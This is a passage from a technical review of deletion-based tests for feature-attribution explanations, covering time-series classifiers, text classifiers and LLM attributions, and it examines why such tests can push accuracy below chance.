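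The AUROC is less vulnerable to this error. It is the probability that a random series from class 1 gets a higher score for class 1 than a random series from class 0. If replacing inputs with zeros lowers every score by the same amount, the classifier may answer "0" for every series, but the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, replacing 30% of the input in SmoothGrad's order lowered the AUROC to about 0.50. A constant shift towards one class can't explain that fall. An AUROC reliably below 0.50 would indicate that the classifier tends to rank the two classes in reverse.

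### The degradation score by class

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared deletion results class by class. They used four public data sets: FordA and FordB (engine sensors, two classes each), Wafer (two classes, with 89% of the test series in one) and ElectricDevices (seven classes). They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each data set and ranked the readings with five methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) and occlusion.

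For each class they drew 300 test series and replaced readings in steps of 2% until half the series was gone. Their six main fills were:

- zero
- the average of nearby readings
- Gaussian noise with the series' own mean and spread
- uniform noise within the series' range
- the reading with its sign flipped
- the series' maximum minus the reading

They also tried constants from −2 to 2.

Their measure, the degradation score, is another version of the gap between Samek and colleagues' two deletion curves:

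DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ),

where m is the number of steps, Lᵢ is the probability of the explained class after i steps with the least relevant readings first, and Mᵢ is the same with the most relevant first. A good ranking gives a positive score, and a ranking in reverse order gives a negative one. Because the score uses probabilities, the study doesn't report accuracy below chance, but it does show how differently two classes can respond to the same fill.

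The class-adjusted score subtracts a penalty for uneven results. With two classes,

DS_c = mean DS − α × ½|DS₁ − DS₀|,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the mean is 0.5, which looks respectable. With α = 1 the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

For two classes of equal size and α = 1, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. The higher score is twice the mean minus the adjusted score. The table applies this to some of the published figures for InceptionTime.

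| Data | Ranking | Fill | Mean | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Occlusion | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | Occlusion | Zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| FordB | Occlusion | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer | Occlusion | Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer | Occlusion | Gaussian noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |
| FordA | Gradient | Zero | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |

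In every row, one class scores close to zero. On FordB it is class 0, whose scores cluster around zero with every main fill, while scores for class 1 vary widely from series to series. The two Wafer rows use the same occlusion ranking. It appears to work well for one class when zeros replace the removed inputs, but it appears backwards for one class when Gaussian noise does, so someone who had tried only the noise would have blamed the explanation.

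Baer and colleagues take a score near zero to mean that deletion had little effect on class 0. However, the score would also be near zero if the probability collapsed immediately in both deletion orders. Only the separate curves for each class can distinguish these two cases.

The adjustment is also weaker with more classes, because the penalty averages the differences over all pairs of classes. If six of seven equally large classes score 1 and the seventh scores 0, the mean is 0.857 and the adjusted score is still 0.714. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may understate the problem on ElectricDevices.

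### Three explanations for the unmoved class

Baer and colleagues suggest that a network learns to associate certain values with certain classes. If zeros resemble class 0, replacing important readings with zeros may strengthen the network's prediction of class 0 even when the ranking is correct. This is a form of missingness bias tied to the fill's value, so changing the value should change the effect. Their results with constant fills give some support for this. With occlusion on FordB, InceptionTime's adjusted score was 0.039 for a fill of 0.5 and −0.076 for a fill of −1. They also found that the fills with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

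An earlier experiment suggests cruder behavior in simpler convolutional networks. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, applied seven attribution methods and 16 fills to these networks. They replaced the highest-ranked readings in each series, starting with the top 1% and going up to the top 75%, until the network's prediction changed. They used the training series, on which the FordA and FordB networks were 99% accurate.

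On FordA, six of the seven methods changed between 1,743 and 1,746 of the 3,601 answers with every fill that replaced single readings, including zero, the highest and lowest values in the data, and values far outside the data. The smaller class has about 1,754 series. On FordB, the count was 1,777 in most of the same tests, and the smaller class has about 1,774 series. The most likely reason for these close matches is that each network gave one default answer to almost any heavily altered series, so only series that had first received the other answer could change. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their FordB network had learned to recognise one class and assign everything else to the other, more like an outlier detector than a classifier.

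Baer and colleagues cite this experiment for the finding that, on most data sets, at most about 60% of series changed label. The published counts fit that description only for FordA:

| Data | Series | Most answers changed by any combination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 2,088 | 58.0% |
| FordB | 3,636 | 3,472 | 95.5% |
| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | 8,906 | 99.8% |

The FordB maximum came from KernelSHAP, another approximation to Shapley values, with zeros in blocks one tenth the length of the series. The counts don't establish a below-chance result, because Schlegel and Keim counted a series as changed whenever its answer first changed, and different series changed after different amounts of deletion. If all those answers had been wrong at the same time, accuracy would have been about 5%, far below chance. But a network that answered "0" to everything after moderate deletion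 and "1" to everything after heavy deletion would also eventually change every answer, and its accuracy would be 50% at both stages. Accuracy at each step, split by class, would show whether it fell below chance.

A third explanation does not assume that the network reacts specially to the fill. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, also found a difference between classes on FordA and attribute it to the number of readings the network needs. A few readings may be enough to recognise a fault, so the probability of "fault" drops as soon as those are removed, whereas evidence for a healthy engine is spread over more readings.

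If that were the whole explanation, the second class should also change once enough readings were replaced. In most of Schlegel and Keim's FordA tests, about half the answers never changed, even with up to 75% of the readings replaced. This favours a default answer, at least for their network. The tests by Baer and colleagues and by Šimić and colleagues stopped at half the series, too soon to show whether the second class would change. Replacing the whole series, with a range of fill values, would help to separate the three explanations. If a different class changes when the fill switches from positive to negative, the network associates values with classes. If the same class changes with every fill, the network has a default.

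### Series with a pattern in a known place

On real engine data nobody knows which readings contain the evidence, so a poor deletion score could reflect a bad ranking. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* by making their own data. Each series has 150 readings of random noise, with a pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a steady rise. In four of the eight data sets the pattern is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long (60 readings against 30).

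They scored each ranking in two ways. One was the degradation score. The other measured how well the highest-ranked readings matched the pattern's true position, using the area A under a precision-recall curve. (Precision is the share of selected readings that belong to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that they cover.) A random ranking would have an area equal to p, the share of the series that the pattern occupies, so they rescaled the result to

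(A − p)/(1 − p),

which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

Averaged over two networks and three attribution methods, attributions matched the pattern's true positions better for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within each class, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. For sine waves of different strengths, integrated gradients on ResNet located the pattern somewhat better in class 1 (0.262 against 0.170), but when the removed inputs were replaced with zeros, its degradation score was −0.067 for class 1 and 0.778 for class 0.

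The averages combine networks that behaved differently. For integrated gradients on InceptionTime with a zero fill, the degradation score was better for class 1 in six of the eight data sets, and the two measures were better for the same class in six. The patterns therefore do not always produce the contradiction between deletion and true position.

Even a perfect explanation can produce a difference between classes in such data. For example, a network might measure the strength of the sine wave, which is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and answer class 1 if the strength exceeds 1.5. A perfect explanation marks the whole wave in both classes. Deleting the wave reduces its strength to zero, so the network always answers class 0. It gets all of class 0 right and all of class 1 wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. The degradation score for class 0 is zero even though the explanation is perfect,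 because neither order of deletion changes the network's answers for that class.

ResNet's results on sine waves were reversed, with the larger score in class 0. Every training series contained a wave, so the data didn't determine how a network should classify a series without one. As with the second small classifier, two networks can classify real inputs the same way but differ on inputs with parts deleted.

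The true positions are also an imperfect standard, because a network may detect a level shift from its edges and ignore the readings in between. An explanation that marks only the edges is then right about the network but scores badly, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Another complication is that their deletion test removes as many readings as the true pattern contains. In the data sets with patterns of different lengths, it removes 30 readings from class 0 and 60 from class 1, so the amount deleted depends on the label.

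### Counting how often the ranking works

Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, had already argued that deleting only the most relevant readings gives misleading results on time series. Their measure, the Perturbation Effect Size, therefore uses both orders of deletion and counts the series on which the ranking works. Let n₊ be the number of series whose class probability falls further with the most relevant readings first, and n₋ the number for which it falls further with the least relevant first. Then

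PES = (n₊ − n₋)/n,

where n is the number of series. The result runs from −1 to 1. The 2025 version gives more weight to early deletions, by a factor that falls with the cube of the share of steps remaining. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

This catches a zero fill that does equal damage in both orders, provided the small remaining differences point in random directions. If they all point the same way, the score can be close to 1 even though the ranking hardly matters. Šimić and colleagues therefore combine PES with the average size of the weighted differences using the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. A PES of 1 and an average difference of 0.01 give about 0.02.

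The combined score passed a basic check on FordA. An untrained ResNet never scored above 0.006 with any ranking or fill, while a trained one reached 0.451. Fills 100 times larger than any reading in the series scored zero on the trained network. But on Wafer, one of those extreme fills scored very well, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the network is reacting sensibly.

Neither version would detect every below-chance result caused by zeros. Both detect damage that occurs wherever the zeros go, but not damage that depends on which feature they replace. In the earlier classifier with a constant input, zeroing the top-ranked feature makes every answer wrong, while zeroing the other feature reduces accuracy to chance. The probability therefore falls further for every input when the most relevant feature is zeroed first, so PES is a perfect 1 even though accuracy is 0%.

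PES can also miss a collapse in one class. If the ranking works on every series in class 1 and makes no consistent difference in class 0, PES is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the ranking works on three quarters of the series in each class and fails on the rest. Computing PES separately for each class would distinguish these cases.

Šimić and colleagues found that the best fill differed between classes on FordA, but they recommend zero, the series' mean and a filter called Laplace as defaults because these worked well across most of their data. On standardised series, zero and the mean are nearly the same fill, and both scored 0.4008 in the FordA test, so they are not independent checks. Testing a suspicion about zeros requires a second fill that puts different values into the series.

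### Training on noisy series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, try to prevent the problem during training. They add normally distributed noise to the training series and replace deleted values with the same kind of noise in the deletion test, so the network has already been trained on it. This differs from retraining after deletion because the attributions explain the same network that was trained on the noise.

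If the noise is added equally to both classes, the network should not learn to associate it with either. That should make the network less likely to default to one class and weaken any below-chance result caused by an unfamiliar fill. But a network trained with noise may still misclassify inputs filled with zeros, so the method would not reveal a fault in a test that uses a zero fill. Investigating zeros would require placing them at random positions during training, much as EVAL-X trained its evaluator on images with random pixels deleted.

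Šimić and colleagues object that someone who needs to explain an existing network often can't retrain it, and that another fill may suit the data better. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found in preliminary tests that adding the noise during training made classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. It left the noise out and compared four fills instead.

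*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) builds on the same framework and plots the distribution of score drops across series as well as the average. When one class collapses and the other doesn't, this plot should have two peaks, one near zero and one at a large drop. Two peaks could also come from easy and hard series within a single class, so the plot needs a separate curve for each true class.

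## Text classifiers and language models with words removed

If a classifier correctly labels the one-line film review "A great cast wasted on a dull script" as "negative" because of "wasted" and "dull", an explanation that ranks those two words first is correct. Deleting them leaves "A great cast on a script", which is slightly awkward English but expresses only praise. The classifier now answers "positive", and the test counts this as an error because it still uses the full review's label. If this happened to enough reviews, accuracy would fall below 50%, by the same mechanism as in the five-vote classifier.

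Other deletions leave ungrammatical text. Without "cast", "on" and "script", the review reads "A great wasted a dull". If a model labels that "positive", the reason might be "great", the broken grammar or something no person would recognise. One advantage of text over spectrograms and brain scans is that people can read what is left and say which label it deserves.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

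The usual deletion scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone),

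with all three probabilities referring to the class predicted for the full text. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Suppose a classifier gives "great" a weight of +2, "wasted" −3, "dull" −2 and every other word zero. If the weights in a review sum to s, the classifier's probability of "negative" is 1/(1 + eˢ). This probability is 0.95 for the full review and 0.12 without "wasted" and "dull", so comprehensiveness is 0.83. If the remaining words had been neutral, the probability would have fallen only to 0.5, and comprehensiveness would have been 0.45. With two classes, comprehensiveness can exceed 0.5 only if the original class becomes less likely than the other. Sufficiency is −0.04 because removing "great" makes the classifier more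 confident in "negative".

Such reversals are easy to miss in averages. On long film reviews, ranking words with LIME gave a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores. That average includes deletions of only 1% of the words, so it could be this low even if the predicted class changed for many reviews once half the words were removed.

### Confident answers to fragments

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words in the reverse order, starting with the least important. After each deletion they recalculated the importance of the remaining words, and they continued for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This removed even words one might expect to be important. Questions about a paragraph and questions about an image both shrank to 2.3 words on average. In SNLI, where a model classifies whether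 a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words on average. One model classified "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a description of a man and a woman dancing in the street. With only "dancing" left, its answer was still "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71.

Accuracy can't fall in this procedure because it stops before the model's answer changes. But the results are a reason for caution about ordinary deletion, since a model can still give a confident answer to a fragment that means nothing to a person.

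Feng and colleagues also tested people on the fragments. On SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, human accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 27.7%. This is below the one third expected from guessing, but the average across all three SNLI classes was 47%.

The same check would help explain a below-chance result. If people also give the shortened reviews the opposite label, the remaining words favour the other class. If people are split while the model is consistently wrong, the model is reacting to something else.

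Training can reduce the problem. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about fragments, the questions about paragraphs shrank only to 5.0 words, and accuracy on full texts hardly changed.

### Similar models with different scores

If models react unpredictably to fragments, two equally accurate models could get very different deletion scores. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found such a difference between BERT and RoBERTa, two language models often fine-tuned as classifiers. They ranked words by integrated gradients and replaced them one at a time with a placeholder until the model's answer changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words replaced when the answer changes, and a text whose answer never changes counts as fully replaced. The last column uses this rule to calculate how early the answer changed for the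 other texts.

| Data | Model | Fidelity | Texts that never changed | Words replaced before a change, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT | 49.1 | 35% | 24% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | BERT | 30.4 | 9% | 67% |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 11.8 | 86% | 16% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 14% | 16% |

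On the Wikipedia comments, the two models were almost equally accurate on intact text, but masking changed BERT's answer on 91% of comments and RoBERTa's on 14%. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, which is close to BERT's rate of change and suggests that BERT calls heavily masked text toxic while RoBERTa calls it harmless. BERT's accuracy would then end near 9% and RoBERTa's near 91%, which is the correct chance level in each case. This is a guess, because Crothers and colleagues don't split the changes by class.

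The film reviews are more informative because the two classes are about equally common. BERT was right on roughly 91% of them and changed its answer on 65%. If all those changes had been in place at once, accuracy would have been between 26% and 44%, depending on how many corrected earlier mistakes. But the changes came at different points, and some probably reversed. In one example, replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%. Replacing the remaining words except "words" then raised it to 95%. BERT would presumably also label a negative review positive if only that neutral word remained.

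A default answer of this kind would change the predictions for about half the reviews and leave accuracy at 50%, so it doesn't explain why 65% changed. At least some predictions that started as the default answer must have switched away from it as words were deleted, as the prediction for the cast-and-script review would in a model that defaults to "negative". This makes accuracy below 50% plausible after moderate deletion, but the flip rates can't establish it.

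Adversarial training, in which a model also learns from adversarial examples, made the scores even harder to compare. Earlier work had suggested that such training raises the scores. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models this way. BERT's fidelity on unaltered film reviews stayed between 45 and 50 whichever attack they used in training, but on a set of online news comments it rose from 10 to between 32 and 81. They recommend against using these scores to decide which of two models is easier to interpret.

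They also point out that masking can itself be an attack. Replacing "vote" in a headline about a recall vote in Venezuela changed the predicted topic from world news to business. The headline is still about world news without that word, so the new prediction is wrong. In the cast-and-script review, by contrast, deletion changes what the text says, and "positive" is a reasonable answer.

### Training on deleted text

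Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question Hooker and colleagues' argument that a fall in accuracy is ambiguous without retraining. They argue that the cause is clear for a given trained model, because replacing the words changed its output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

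Hase and colleagues object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, while deletion scores can depend on other things. Suppose a model learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces each word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model's response to the placeholder depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and every deletion score depends on that response. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned".

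Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points, averaged over six data sets, but made random deletions much less damaging, reducing the loss of accuracy by up to 22.9 points.

They also compared ways of removing a word. In ordinary models, using a placeholder or hiding the word from the network's attention did the least harm. Averaging over plausible replacement words keeps the text closest to normal English, but it was often more than 10 points worse, possibly because a replacement can add its own evidence, as "shines" would in place of "wasted". After counterfactual training, the methods they retested were nearly equivalent.

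To find good explanations, they searched for the deletions that most reduced the probability of the predicted class, using up to about 1,000 runs of the model per text. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for their best search method. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the average probability left on the originally predicted class is at most 100 minus the score.

| Data | Ordinary model | After counterfactual training | Most left, ordinary | Most left, after training |
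|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 88.0 | 86.2 | 12% | 14% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 72.8 | 47.8 | 27% | 52% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 56.3 | 38.7 | 44% | 61% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 40.0 | 27.0 | 60% | 73% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 37.7 | 24.1 | 62% | 76% |

The scores fell substantially except on SNLI, so unfamiliar deletions had probably inflated them. BoolQ has two classes, and one covers about 62% of the questions. A model that always gave the rarer answer after the deletions would still leave about 38% on the original class, on average. Ordinary models left at most 27%, so the deletions must have pushed different questions towards different wrong answers. After counterfactual training, the upper bound is 52%, which is too high to show whether this still happened.

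On SNLI, counterfactual training made almost no difference. The original class kept a probability of at most 14%, whereas a model that gave every input the same answer would leave it about a third. These are probabilities, not accuracies, but unfamiliarity with deletions is unlikely to be the cause. Deleting a single word can reverse the relation between two sentences. For example, "A man is asleep" implies "A man is not awake", but contradicts it once "not" is deleted. The search could also have found adversarial deletions, as the mask searches on ImageNet did, and counterfactual training wouldn't rule those out.

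### A two-class accuracy well below one half

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed a similar remedy called masked fine-tuning. In half of each training batch, they replace a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a placeholder. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on intact text across 16 data sets. Without this training, its accuracy on fully masked text fell below that of always giving the most common answer, though it may simply have been giving a less common answer every time.

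The deletion test masks the top-ranked 10% of words, reranks the rest, masks another 10%, and repeats this until no words are left. None of the text studies described so far states a two-class accuracy below 50%, and neither do Madsen and colleagues. But they note that signed rankings "can trick the model into predicting the opposite label", and their published scores show the size of this effect.

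Let B be the average accuracy over the whole test when words go in random order, P the average for a given ranking, and E the accuracy when every word is masked. They report two scores:

ACU = B − P and RACU = (B − P)/(B − E).

If RACU is above 100%, P is less than E, so on average the model did worse with part of the text than with none of it. Dividing ACU by RACU gives B − E, which is about 30 points on SST-2. Accuracy on fully masked text should be near 51%, the share of the more common class. B is then about 81%, and P can be calculated for each ranking. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to single words, and beam search looks for the masking order that lowers the probability fastest.

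| Ranking | ACU | RACU | Implied average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, signed | 56.4 | 187% | 25% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 171% | 30% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 106% | 49% |
| Leave-one-out, sign ignored | 16.6 | 55% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients, sign ignored | 13.7 | 45% | 67% |
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | −12% | 85% |

These averages include the intact text, on which the model is 94% accurate, and the fully masked text. At the nine steps in between, accuracy would have averaged about 25% for signed leave-one-out and 19% for beam search. The test set has 872 sentences, so an accuracy below about 46% is unlikely to be due to luck.

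This is the clearest evidence of a below-chance effect in text, and unfamiliar placeholders are a poor explanation for it. The model was trained on texts with every level of masking. Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare its internal activity on selectively and randomly masked texts, and consistently found no difference, though they acknowledge that such a test can never prove that the inputs are familiar. Like the EVAL-X evaluator, however, the model was trained only on random masks. Among reviews with random gaps, "A great cast … on a … script" is usually positive, so "positive" is the best answer. It is wrong here because the selective masking removed the criticism.

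Ignoring the sign of the scores raised average accuracy under leave-one-out from 30% to 65%, as the opposing-evidence reading predicts. Keeping the sign does not guarantee a good ranking, however, since signed input times gradient did worse than random order.

The published algorithm ranks words for the true label, which leaks that label into the test, as in the brain-scan study. The leak matters little here because the model was right on 94% of the intact sentences, so ranking words for the originally predicted class could raise the averages by at most six points.

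The other complication, which is harder to dismiss, is that many SST-2 sentences surely contain no phrase as clearly opposed to their label as "a great cast". The sentences are short, about 12 words in the sample that Crothers and colleagues used. To be wrong on three quarters of them, the model must sometimes have relied on slight positive or negative associations of neutral words. Beam search is especially likely to find these because it optimises the deletion score directly. Asking people to label the shortened sentences would show how many of the reversals a reader would share. Another check would be to replace the deleted words with neutral ones, and Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase among the possible reference inputs for a sentence. For example, "A great cast working on a new script" still sounds positive but has no gap for the model to react to.

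### Language models that write their answers

An attribution method for a large language model such as Llama or Mistral scores the words of the prompt for each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test for such scores. The test treats each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and sets the numerical representation of the other words to zero. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more words. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then appeared better at identifying sufficient evidence (0.132 against 0.089).

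Their correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average over the m words equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π.

Scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 would keep 47% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which keep 28%. Squaring doesn't change how the words rank, and every method now keeps the same expected share. The test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

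To measure the effect of deletion, Huang and Chan compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let H be the distance after a partial deletion and H₀ the distance after zeroing the whole input. The two scores are

π-Soft-NC = H/H₀, when high-scoring words are more likely to go,

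π-Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H)/H₀, when they are more likely to stay.

π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, except that higher is better for both. The evaluators' own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, at 0.919 for Llama and 0.520 for Mistral, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random attribution scores. No method was consistently best on π-Soft-NS. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. On SST-2 with Mistral, random scores had the highest π-Soft-NC.

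On BoolQ with Llama, every method's π-Soft-NC was above 1.5, so deleting part of the input changed the output more than deleting all of it. This resembles accuracy that falls below chance and then recovers. But random scores reached 1.89, so the effect didn't require a good ranking. The ratio is also large whenever H₀ is small, as it would be if the model's answer to an empty input matched its original one. When Huang and Chan held the attention weights at their values for the intact text, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.70. The excess may therefore have come from the model shifting its attention among the remaining words.

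The Hellinger distance has no direction, so it can't show whether the output moved towards a wrong answer. A separate deletion test on two-class tasks recorded how often the answer flipped. The highest flip rate for any method and model, averaged over the course of deletion, was 0.355. That average is compatible with the model collapsing to one answer, which would flip about half the texts by the end, but it doesn't rule out a flip rate above one half at some steps.

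### What counts as chance for generated text

Unlike a classifier, a language model can give an answer that isn't one of the permitted classes. Suppose a prompt asks for "Positive" or "Negative", and after deletion 40% of the replies are something else, such as a request for the full review. If the model guesses evenly in the other 60%, its accuracy is 30%. The correct chance level is also 30%, rather than 50%, because replies that name neither class can never match a label. Huang and Chan dealt with a version of this problem by adding the marker that opens the assistant's turn to Llama's prompts, because otherwise the model might not answer in the required format. Comparing only the probabilities of the two permitted words would restore a chance level of 50% on balanced data.

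Open questions have no such list of possible answers. If the prompt asks why a character in a story left home, many sentences are correct, and the probability of a correct reply by luck depends on how generously the examiner marks. Shuffling the reference answers can provide a substitute for 1/K. The examiner marks each reply against the reference answer for its own prompt, then against reference answers for other prompts. Equal scores would correspond to chance, and reliably lower scores against the replies' own references would be equivalent to below-chance accuracy.

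The model should also rewrite its reply from the beginning after each deletion. Each new token depends on the reply so far as well as on the prompt, so a partial reply can preserve the evidence that the test deleted.
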